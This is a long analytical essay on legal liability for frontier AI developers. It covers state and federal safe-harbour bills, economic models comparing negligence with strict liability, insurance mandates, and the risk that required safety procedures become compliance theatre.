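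Granting immunity only above a minimum size of harm has a strange result. If a careless developer's model seriously injured 99 people, all of them could sue, but if it injured 100 in one of the listed ways, none could. Neither route would cover a gang that directed a model to shut down a power grid, because the gang would be using no listed weapon and the model would not be acting alone. The developer could still be liable however many people died.

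A developer would lose its protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), said the bill set the bar very low because intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved.

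In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and, when it released the model, a report summarising its tests. The protocol had to cover seven subjects, including testing, risk thresholds, cybersecurity and monitoring after release, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. The developer had to disclose "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, and could apparently comply by saying that it would not. The developer also chose its own thresholds and could redact trade secrets and proprietary information without giving reasons.

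The developer also had to follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. On a literal reading, it could promise to monitor the model, stop a month after release and keep its immunity, unless a court found that reckless. It did not need a new protocol or report if it reasonably foresaw no material difference in capability or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

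A company with a broadly similar protocol could also qualify through another government's arrangements:

- It could agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice.
- It could sign an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation, and allowing the agency to release information about models already public.

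These provisions would have spared companies duplicate paperwork. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed the European code and had held testing agreements with a federal agency since 2024, so they might have gained immunity for little extra effort. The European route required a company to agree to the requirements but did not separately require it to comply with them. The federal route required an evaluation but did not require the model to do well in it. Releasing a model after alarming results might count as reckless, though the victims would have to prove that it was.

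SB 3444 would have lapsed entirely if federal law imposed overlapping requirements. It also provided no fund for victims, unlike American nuclear law, whose insurance pools paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, according to PPC Land (2026). The victims of a careless developer could have sued only others at fault, such as a terrorist, who might have no assets.

### OpenAI's reversal and the bill's fate

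OpenAI testified for the bill in the spring of 2026. According to PPC Land, its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer argued for consistent rules across the country instead of laws that vary by state. Another spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while keeping AI available to people and businesses.

Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Munis reports that Anthropic preferred SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans, created a system for reporting incidents and made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Weil called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible". Cunningham himself soon said that sweeping relief from liability was highly unlikely to survive into the final version.

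In May OpenAI reversed its position. Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" (quoted in Miller 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that people had mistaken the company's silence on liability for approval. This explanation is weak, since immunity was the bill's central provision. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed another bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits of the largest developers and became law in July.

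SB 3444 never left committee. The bill's official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, when the last deadline for committee action expired.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 moved from near the strong end of the scale to the weak end. The March 2025 version gave developers an affirmative defence to claims for injury or property damage if a private body approved by the state had certified their model. Only intentional misconduct was excluded. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis, called this near-total immunity. In its example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious faults and sends the cars out anyway. If one kills a pedestrian, the family can recover nothing from the company or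 the developer.

The author then agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care. A claimant could rebut the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, so it would have given developers little protection beyond what they ordinarily had.

By the summer of 2026 the bill no longer offered even that, and instead proposed a state commission to write voluntary safety standards. In a letter, BSA, a software industry association, welcomed amendments in August that removed the commission and its standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 9 September. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising expert auditors, but developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified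 standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

A court would probably have reached that position without the statute, but developers and claimants now know that an audit carries some weight. A critical audit could help the claimant as much as a favourable one helps the developer. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the final bill and a companion measure on registering auditors, while BSA opposed both because national and international standards were still developing.

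### The RISE Act

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from claims over AI errors when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use their products to serve clients. To qualify, according to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, a developer must publish two documents before release: a model card describing the system and its limits, and a specification of how the system should behave. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

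The developer would also have to update these documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or identifying a significant way in which the system fails, according to Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*. Reckless or fraudulent developers would get no immunity.

These terms are considerably stricter than those of SB 3444. Professionals would remain responsible for checking the system's output and for the advice they give, according to *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025). A victim would therefore still have somebody to sue, such as a doctor who could have spotted the mistake. But if a careful doctor would have missed it, the patient might have no claim against either the doctor or the developer. The bill was still in its first committee in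 June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

### The argument over a federal waiver

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly rejected a federal exemption on 15 September 2026, telling a House committee that the government should not "give these labs a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". A week later, Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reported that Bessent had repeated the point on television. He objected to companies warning of a 10% chance of extinction while asking the government to relieve them of liability.

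It is less clear that anyone was asking for this. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) mentions two requests. One was OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill, whose shield the company had disavowed four months earlier. The other was from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, for "certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. That waiver would not stop an injured person from suing.

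Bessent could not settle the question either, because an exemption from state injury claims would need an act of Congress. He urged both houses not to consider one, arguing that liability is the best guarantee of safety. But refusing an exemption only preserves whatever liability already exists. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt current law covers AI agents acting on their own. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that nobody might be liable.

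### Practices frozen too early, or written by the companies they protect

Lawmakers who write a list of practices have to know which ones work. The frameworks in Ohio's Act draw on decades of experience with data breaches, but no one has comparable experience of preventing an AI catastrophe. A list written now might protect developers for using methods that researchers later find useless. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee feared a "check-the-box" approach, in which a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. A business using a certified model might prefer not to examine it, so that nobody could show the business had caused harm intentionally.

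Supporters reply that approvals can expire. Under the first version of SB 813, a certifying body had to reapply every three years, and the state could remove it sooner if new technology made its methods obsolete. But three years is a long time in AI, and the defence depended only on whether the model was certified when the injury happened. Consumer and child advocacy groups objected that a developer could keep its protection while the state was removing the body that had certified its model. Ohio's method is better because the legal standard changes whenever the outside framework does, though a business can still rely on the old version for up to a year.

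Companies may also influence the list. Developers have most of the expertise, and under SB 3444 each would have written its own protocol. Private certifiers might be no stricter. The committee's staff expected them to lower their standards to compete for customers, and pointed out that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier.

The obvious remedy is to have outsiders set the standards, but California's attempt pleased few people in the industry. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a proposed seven-member commission that would have included two industry representatives, an academic, and representatives of workers and civil society. It would have reviewed its standards at least once a year. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI, from health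 care to transport. The final law instead directs the agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It also lets companies pay their auditors if the payment does not depend on the result.

California's trial lawyers raised a more basic objection in 2025. They argued that a developer that meets a certifier's standards can already tell the jury so, and will probably win if those standards are good. On this view, a stronger safe harbour makes a difference mainly when the standards are inadequate, and in that case the developer should not win.

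That is nearly right, but it leaves out the burden of waiting years for an unpredictable verdict. For familiar harms such as data breaches, a legislature might reasonably accept a few unjust results in exchange for clear rules that most businesses follow. The exchange is much worse for catastrophes, where people know least about what works and the uncompensated losses would be largest. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, suggested requiring developers to carry insurance instead, so that insurers would have a reason to work out the risks.

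A safe harbour can also require only disclosure. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a confidential federal programme within ten days can generally avoid a fine or licence suspension. The regulator learns about dangers it would otherwise miss, and injured passengers can still sue. An AI developer that promptly reports a dangerous test result could receive similar relief from regulatory penalties, while remaining open to lawsuits from people its model harmed.

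## Which rules give developers the stronger reason to be safe

Money cannot undo a catastrophe, so liability law helps mainly by giving companies a reason to be careful beforehand. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how strong that reason is under different rules. Their best-known result is that negligence and strict liability give companies equally strong reasons to be careful, but it rests on assumptions that frontier AI does not meet.

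### When everyone knows the odds

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer can choose among three safety programmes. Without any of them, its model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The best programme for society is the one that minimises the sum of its own cost and the remaining expected harm.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $4 billion |
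| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $400 million |

A developer that can pay for the whole loss will choose the comprehensive programme under strict liability, because it then bears the expected costs totalled in the last column. It will make the same choice under negligence if courts set the comprehensive programme as the standard of care. Meeting that standard costs $200 million and frees the developer from liability, whereas stopping at the advanced programme would cost it $1.05 billion on average.

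This standard result in the economics of accidents goes back to work by John Brown in 1973. It assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, the developer can pay, courts know where to set the standard, and victims can prove what injured them. Even then, the rules differ in one respect, because a strictly liable developer pays for the harm that remains after it has taken proper care and so also has a reason to release fewer models.

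### When people disagree about the odds

Joshua Teitelbaum dropped the assumption of known probabilities in *A Unilateral Accident Model under Ambiguity* (2007). The injurer in his model has an estimate of the accident risk but does not fully trust it, so he gives extra weight to the best and worst possible outcomes. As trust in the estimate falls, an optimistic injurer takes less care and a pessimistic one takes more. Neither strict liability nor negligence is then reliably efficient, but negligence is less affected, because a company that knows what the standard requires will often meet it whatever it thinks of the odds. Chakravarty and Kelsey, in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, also find that negligence is likely to do better, in a model where both the victim and the injurer can affect the loss.

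The economist Luigi Franzoni looked at a different problem, in which each side is sure of its own estimate but the estimates differ. The model in Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, assumes that both estimates are reasonable on the evidence and that each side knows the other's. The sides agree on the cost of precautions and the size of the harm, and neither minds risk for its own sake. Under strict liability the injurer chooses the level of care, x, that minimises

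c(x) + p<sub>I</sub>(x) × d

where c(x) is the cost of care, p<sub>I</sub>(x) is the injurer's estimate of the probability of harm, and d is the damages it would pay. Under negligence, the ideal standard of care minimises

c(x) + p<sub>V</sub>(x) × h

where p<sub>V</sub>(x) is the victim's estimate and h is the harm. The victim's estimate counts because a careful injurer owes nothing, so the victim bears the loss. Strict liability therefore follows the injurer's view of the danger, and negligence follows the victim's.

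Suppose a developer puts the chance of an accident at 1% and the public puts it at 2%. A promise to pay the public an extra $100 after an accident is worth $2 to the public and costs the developer $1 by its own estimate. Both sides gain from the promise, so the best rule in the model is strict liability with damages larger than the harm. If the developer thinks an accident is more likely than the public does, both sides gain if the public bears the loss, so a negligence rule is better.

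Franzoni suggests that AI products belong in the first category, because consumers may reasonably be sceptical of them. That seems right for a chatbot whose maker is more confident in it than its users are. It is less clear for catastrophes, since some developers' own leaders warn about them more strongly than most people do. In the model, those warnings would favour a negligence rule, because people who worry less should mind less about bearing the loss. A rule can be better by the parties' own estimates without preventing more accidents.

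The model is less conclusive about which rule produces more care. A developer takes more care under strict liability with the ideal damages than under negligence if it thinks harm is less likely than the public does but has more faith in precautions. The opposite beliefs lead it to take more care under negligence. The most worrying developer doubts both the danger and the value of safeguards. Under strict liability with ordinary damages, it takes less care than a negligence standard based on the public's view would require.

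But a confident enough developer would also ignore the standard. In the example of the $50 million precaution against a $200 billion harm, a developer that believes the lowest estimate, 1 in 100,000, expects to lose only $2 million by going without the precaution. It will therefore not buy the precaution under strict liability, or under negligence even if it knows that a court would call the omission careless. Franzoni sets such cases aside because strict liability is then the better rule by his measure, but only a rule enforced before the harm, such as a precautionary duty, is likely to make the developer buy the precaution.

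The earlier *Liability law and uncertainty spreading* (Franzoni, 2015) assumes that people's estimates are right on average but that they dislike not knowing the odds. The better rule then depends partly on whether the harms occur together. If a product might injure each of 1,000 people independently, the uncertainty is about equally burdensome whoever bears it. If it will injure either all of them or none, the variance of the company's total bill is 1,000 times the sum of the variances of the individual losses. Negligence then spreads the uncertainty better by leaving each person with a small part of it.

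A flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, so the case for negligence seems to apply. But the mathematics behind that case relies on an approximation for small losses, and losing a home or a life in a catastrophe is not a small loss. Franzoni (2015), in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, also gives conditions that favour strict liability, which are that the injurer is less averse to risk and ambiguity than the victim and can make less ambiguous estimates of the danger. A frontier developer can probably make better estimates than the public.

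### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experiments can show whether people respond to the rules as the models predict. In *Self-Insurance And Liability Insurance Under Ambiguity*, Pannequin and Ropaul report an experiment they ran near Paris in 2015 with 124 participants, excluding two from the analysis. In each round, a participant had 10,000 units of play money, worth €10, and ran an activity that might damage the environment. Participants could spend up to 1,000 units on precautions to reduce any damage, and spending 400 minimized the expected total cost.

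In some rounds participants knew that the chance of an accident was 10%. In others it could be 0%, 10% or 20%, depending on the unknown colours of two balls in an urn. Under strict liability they paid for all the damage. Under negligence they paid nothing if they had spent at least 400 units. Everyone played under both rules, with and without the chance to buy insurance. The table shows how often they spent more than the ideal amount.

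| Rule | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | 51% | 69% |
| Strict liability, insurance available | 28% | 29% |
| Negligence, no insurance | 4% | 4% |
| Negligence, insurance available | 2% | 4% |

In every version of the game, more than half the choices under negligence were exactly 400 units, compared with less than half under strict liability. The standard result therefore failed even when participants knew the odds. Not knowing the odds widened the gap between the rules only when participants could not insure, because it made those under strict liability more cautious.

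In an earlier test, about 43% of participants had shown that they liked unknown odds. The theory predicted that these people would spend too little under strict liability. They did so when they could buy insurance but, contrary to the prediction, spent too much when they could not.

The success of negligence in the experiment is better evidence that people will meet a clear standard than that negligence law supplies one, because the instructions told participants exactly where the threshold for negligence was, and frontier developers have no such figure. The result is also limited because participants could not cause more damage than they could pay for, and because their precautions reduced the size of the damage, not its probability.

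The rules may also affect behaviour through people's sense of right and wrong. In *Laws and Norms*, an experiment by Bruno Deffains, Romain Espinosa and Claude Fluet, participants could take actions that benefited themselves but might cost strangers money. Both rules strengthened participants' concern for the strangers, and the results suggest that strict liability strengthened it more. People also make a company's decisions, but a company with investors and competitors may behave differently from a person in a laboratory.

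### When the harm is larger than the company

Ramakrishnan's example shows what happens when a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because losses beyond what it can pay are no threat to it. The developer has only $5 billion, so in a $200 billion catastrophe it loses $5 billion and its victims bear the rest. The table shows what it expects to pay under strict liability.

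| Programme | Cost | Expected loss of its own assets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would save society about $1.6 billion more. A negligence rule can do somewhat better. If courts set the standard at the advanced programme, the developer complies, because it can spend $50 million and owe nothing after a catastrophe, whereas it expects to pay $60 million with the basic programme.

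If courts set the standard at the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the developer goes back to the basic one, because moving up would cost another $190 million and save at most $50 million in expected liability. The ideal standard therefore produces less safety than a lower one would. In Ramakrishnan's own example, the incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme is far too weak, although he writes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes.

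These figures assume that the developer knows the standard. Suppose it is sure that a jury would condemn the basic programme but unsure about the advanced one. The advanced programme is then worth buying only if the developer thinks the jury is at least 60% likely to approve of it. At 50%, the developer would expect to pay $62.5 million with the advanced programme, so it keeps the basic one. Vague standards therefore weaken the main advantage that negligence has over strict liability when a company can't pay.

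A vague standard can make a poor company less careful, but it may make one that can pay for the harm more careful, as Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Suppose a solvent developer sees a 20% chance that a jury would condemn the advanced programme. Its expected cost is then $250 million, made up of the $50 million programme and a fifth of the $1 billion expected harm. It would do better to spend $200 million on the comprehensive programme if that was certain to satisfy the jury.

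With the figures in this example, a strictly liable developer would move up to the advanced programme once it had more than $8 billion to lose, and to the comprehensive one above $37.5 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google, has far more than that, so the example describes a start-up better than it describes the largest developers. A highly valued start-up is harder to place. Its owners have a great deal to lose on paper, but a catastrophe might wipe out much of that value whatever the courts decided, leaving less for liability to take.

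Larger harms would make even the biggest companies judgment-proof. Ramakrishnan also imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the company would lose everything if either harm occurred, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company had been careful.

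He adds that this helps a company's lawyers in internal arguments, because under negligence they can tell managers that better testing may save the firm from ruin. They cannot make that argument under strict liability, and the decision may be left to people whose professions make them less cautious.

The threat of bankruptcy can also make a developer more reckless. If a company has caused a disaster and expects the lawsuit to bankrupt it, it has little left to lose from a second disaster. Its best hope may be a risky new product that earns enough to pay the claims. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. A negligence rule weakens the temptation, because the company might win the first case and a reckless new venture might prejudice the jury. But Ramakrishnan thinks any exposure to liability on that scale creates some temptation. He fears that a developer in financial trouble would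 race even faster to build superhuman AI.

### When liability changed in practice

Field studies show that the ability to pay affects how companies behave. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examined oil and gas producers in Texas, which have to plug their old wells and clean up their pollution. A small producer could avoid much of the cost by going bankrupt. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring producers to post a bond, which they typically bought from an insurer. The insurer had to pay if a producer abandoned its wells, so it had a reason to charge risky producers more or turn them away.

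About 6% of producers left the market almost immediately. Most were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 5% on average, and environmental outcomes, including groundwater pollution, improved sharply. This is good evidence that some companies had been operating only because other people bore part of their costs. It does not show that bonds would work as well for frontier AI, because insurers in Texas could base their prices on thousands of producers and a long record of what abandoned wells cost.

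Liability can also discourage useful work, especially when it falls on a company that can pay damages but had little to do with the danger. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) studies such a case. Around 1990, many patients had trouble with jaw implants made by a small company, Vitek. Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

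Galasso and Luo found that patents on medical implants fell by about 36% relative to patents on other medical devices, but they found no significant fall in patents on the suppliers' own materials. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers from lawsuits over implants. Patents don't measure safety, so some of the implants that were never developed might have been dangerous. But the suppliers stopped selling to implant makers because of the lawsuits, not because anyone had weighed the implants' benefits against their risks.

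Something similar could happen in AI if a start-up built its product on a large developer's model and then went bankrupt. Injured users would sue the developer instead, which might respond by cutting off many careful start-ups along with careless ones. This is a reason to ask who controls the danger before deciding who should pay, and it supports Ramakrishnan's worry about lost benefits.

### The cost of finding out

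All these comparisons take the developer's knowledge as given, but liability also affects how hard a developer looks for dangers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw that would do $100 million of harm. A test costing $3 million would reveal the flaw, and repairing it would cost $20 million. Testing, and repairing if necessary, costs $5 million on average and prevents $10 million of expected harm.

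| Rule | Cost without testing | Cost with testing | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Negligence, judged on what the developer knew | $0 | $5 million | No |
| Negligence, judged on what it should have found out | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |

The middle row is zero because a developer that doesn't know whether the flaw exists is not careless if it declines to spend $20 million repairing something that probably isn't there. Steven Shavell made the general point in 1992 that strict liability gives companies the right reason to investigate, while negligence does so only if courts ask what a company should have learned. English judges asked this in *Vacwell*, where the chemical company lost because it had not searched the literature properly.

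This result may not hold when causation is hard to prove. Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) argued that the ordinary rule on causation rewards chemical companies for not testing. A claimant has to prove that the chemical causes the disease, and the best evidence would often come from research that the manufacturer never did. Suppose that in the example, a victim without test records has only a 40% chance of proving that the model caused the harm. A developer that does not test then expects to pay $4 million, which is less than the $5 million cost of testing and repair, so it chooses not to test even under strict liability.

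Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is in one respect worse under strict liability, because a victim then needs little more than evidence of causation. Under negligence, a developer that avoids leaving evidence may look careless. But negligence also discourages testing, because a record of known risks can prove carelessness and may bring punitive damages. He doubts that strict liability would remove the fear of creating such a record, because juries could still award more against a company that had knowingly taken a risk.

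The incentive not to look for dangers is more troubling in AI than in most industries. A drug company must test a drug before selling it, but in much of the world a developer can release a frontier model without a regulator's approval. The public also depends on developers to discover the dangers. Yet developers do test their models and publish long reports on the results, so liability has not stopped them from looking. It probably has more effect on which questions they pursue, how they record the answers and whether they follow up a result that could be alarming or harmless.

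Ramakrishnan proposes several changes that a legislature could make:

- A developer that loses a case would pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harm, or had not made reasonable efforts to do so.
- It would also pay extra if it had not hired competent and independent outsiders to look for risks of that kind.
- After a catastrophe, its directors and senior officers would be personally liable if the company had not hired such outsiders.
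- Penalties or personal liability would also follow if it had omitted a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that could plausibly have prevented the catastrophe.

Extra damages would make ignorance more expensive, but only after a victim had won, and a company that concealed the evidence well might never lose. They would also have no effect on a company that is already bankrupt. Personal liability is more promising in that case, because the people making the decisions have something to lose even when the company does not. But no executive could pay for more than a tiny part of a catastrophe, and cautious people might refuse the job.

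A court could apply the rule about other developers' precautions without estimating any probability, because it would only have to ask what a comparable company had done. But a developer might hesitate to try a new safeguard if doing so exposed the whole industry, including itself in later years, to penalties for leaving it out.

Ramakrishnan himself does not think these measures would be enough. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because little was known about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now says that such capabilities are emerging. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce the risks before anyone is hurt, and independent people to check that they do.

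### Insurers as regulators

An insurer could be one of those independent checks, and compulsory insurance could also reduce the insolvency problem. Suppose the $5 billion developer had to buy $40 billion of cover, at a price equal to the insurer's expected payout. The premium would be $400 million with the basic programme, $200 million with the advanced one and $40 million with the comprehensive one. Including the programme itself, the developer would pay a total of $410 million, $250 million or $240 million. The comprehensive programme would be the cheapest, even though the insurance would cover only a fifth of the possible harm.

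This works only if the insurer can tell which programme the developer is running. If it charges everyone the same premium, the developer can save money by cutting back on safety and leaving the insurer to pay. Economists call this moral hazard. Pannequin and Ropaul found a similar effect in an experiment where nobody inspected participants or set conditions. Strictly liable participants spent less on precautions once they could buy cover.

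Real insurers can limit moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging careless customers more, inspecting them or refusing to cover them. They have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. But other insurers have underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged customers to hide information. To explain the difference, Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that their cover creates.

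For that to happen, there must be a problem for an insurer to correct. Companies may be judgment-proof, expect a government rescue, compete too fiercely to spend enough on safety, or have overconfident managers. Insurers can do more about catastrophes that hurt strangers than about small risks and injuries to a company's own customers, because customers already punish unsafe products by going elsewhere. By that reasoning, insurance would matter more for a model that attacks other companies' computers than for a chatbot that gives its user bad advice.

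Trout finds most of these problems in frontier AI. Developers are racing for market share, and each has too little reason to pay for safety research that would also help its rivals. One company's disaster could ruin every developer's reputation, much as the Three Mile Island accident hurt the whole nuclear industry. Many of the firms are also young and have optimistic founders.

Whether insurers could correct these problems depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works. Frontier AI does much worse on this part of the test because the risks are new and change quickly, only a few companies would buy the cover, and one event could produce an enormous claim. Insurers would have no past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Policies also typically exclude such risks, so Trout does not expect insurers to make frontier AI safer unless governments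 intervene.

Trout proposes a narrow insurance mandate that would cover catastrophic risks and apply to a few major developers. It would encourage a single specialised insurer, because an insurer without rivals does not have to cut prices or relax inspections to keep customers. A developer could not meet the mandate through an insurer it alone owned, because that would not transfer the risk to anyone else. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research.

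Trout also thinks that insurance works best under strict liability, which does not depend on fault, whereas Ramakrishnan favours negligence partly because developers may be unable to pay. They disagree less than they seem to, because the case for each rule depends on whether developers are insured. If developers have little to lose and no insurance, negligence gives them a better reason to be careful, provided the standard is clear and affordable. If they must carry enough insurance and the insurer can see how careful they are, their inability to pay no longer weakens strict liability, and the insurer has a stronger reason to inspect them.

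The second arrangement depends on an insurer that does not yet exist. Trout prefers a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Developers in a mutual would pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to insist that the others be careful. They also know more about the technology than any outside insurer. But they would be competitors inspecting each other's most secret work, and they might all prefer low premiums to strict inspections.

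## Whether required procedures produce safety or only paperwork

Inspections can improve safety only if the company changes what it does, and the same is true of most other ways to discharge a duty when nobody can estimate the danger. A judge or regulator can check that a developer ran its tests, wrote its assessment and hired its auditor. Critics of rules that require these steps warn of compliance theatre, in which the developer does all of this and the public is no safer.

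### A definition that can be tested

"Compliance theatre" is easy to use as an insult, so it needs a definition that allows evidence to show when the label is wrong. A procedure is compliance theatre if the company follows it, the danger it addresses stays the same, and the law still gives the company credit for it, such as a legal defence, a smaller fine or permission to carry on. The term doesn't cover a company that ignores its own procedure, which has broken a rule or a promise, or a useless procedure that earns no legal credit, which only wastes money.

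It is usually easy to find out whether a company followed a procedure and what credit it received, but much harder to tell whether the procedure reduced the danger if the disaster it is meant to prevent is rare. Suppose a company has a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster each year, and an effective procedure would cut that to 1 in 1,000. The company has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster if its procedure is effective, and a 90% chance if the procedure has no effect. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after ten years without a disaster, be only about 52% confident that the procedure is effective.

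The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), written by a committee of the US National Academies, warns that a long period without a major accident may convince regulators of pipelines and oil rigs that their rules are working when they are not. Many observers thought America's offshore drilling rules were working well until the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers. Weeks earlier, President Obama had said that new technology had made drilling significantly safer.

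When a risk can't be quantified, nobody can put a figure such as 1 in 100 on the chance of harm. A company choosing between a thorough procedure and one that produces only paperwork knows that the second is cheaper, but not how much safety either provides. If it chooses the paperwork, probably nobody will find out until a disaster happens.

### How judges come to accept symbols

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American courts came to give employers credit for their procedures. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to show that they were complying. Employers responded by creating grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. Managers came to see these as signs of a lawful workplace, and lawyers and judges later did too. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) call this process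 legal endogeneity, in which the organisations a law regulates help to decide what counts as compliance.

A study of a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures, and ultimately inferred from the mere presence of a procedure that the employer had not discriminated. Judges were most likely to do so when the claimant had little clout, or when the legal theory required them to rule on something about the employer that nobody could observe.

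The last finding is the most relevant to AI. A judge cannot observe how likely a model was to cause a catastrophe, but can easily see that its developer published a safety framework. Judges will probably be at least as tempted to infer low risk from the framework as they were to make similar inferences in discrimination cases.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, a statistical analysis of cases from a similar period, shows that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such procedures without examining them. The judges may still have been right, because employers with good procedures may discriminate less and so deserve to win more often. Court opinions cannot settle this, because they record what judges believed about a workplace rather than what happened there. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's later book, lists as an open question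 under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective.

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) criticises American law more broadly. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, for example, a convicted organisation can receive a lower sentence if it had an "effective" compliance programme, and failing to prevent the offence does not by itself make a programme ineffective. This rule is fair because no programme stops every employee, but it also means that the offence, the clearest sign that a programme exists only on paper, is not enough to disqualify it.

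Krawiec argued that a company can easily copy the outward signs of an effective compliance programme, and that courts find it hard to judge afterwards whether the programme was effective. Companies might want an ineffective programme because breaking the law can be profitable if penalties are low or detection is unreliable, and because managers may keep the gains from misconduct while shareholders bear most of the losses.

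Honest companies suffer too, because the law treats companies without the usual compliance structures harshly, and even those committed to obeying the law have to buy them. The lawyers and consultants who sell compliance programmes have an obvious interest in this. Krawiec thought most managers were sincere, but objected to giving the programmes so much legal weight when there was so little evidence that they worked. The defeated Illinois bill SB 3444 would have given them even more weight by offering immunity to developers that published and followed protocols they had designed themselves.

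### A safety case written to confirm safety

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the official inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

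The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became a "tick-box" exercise, according to the review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

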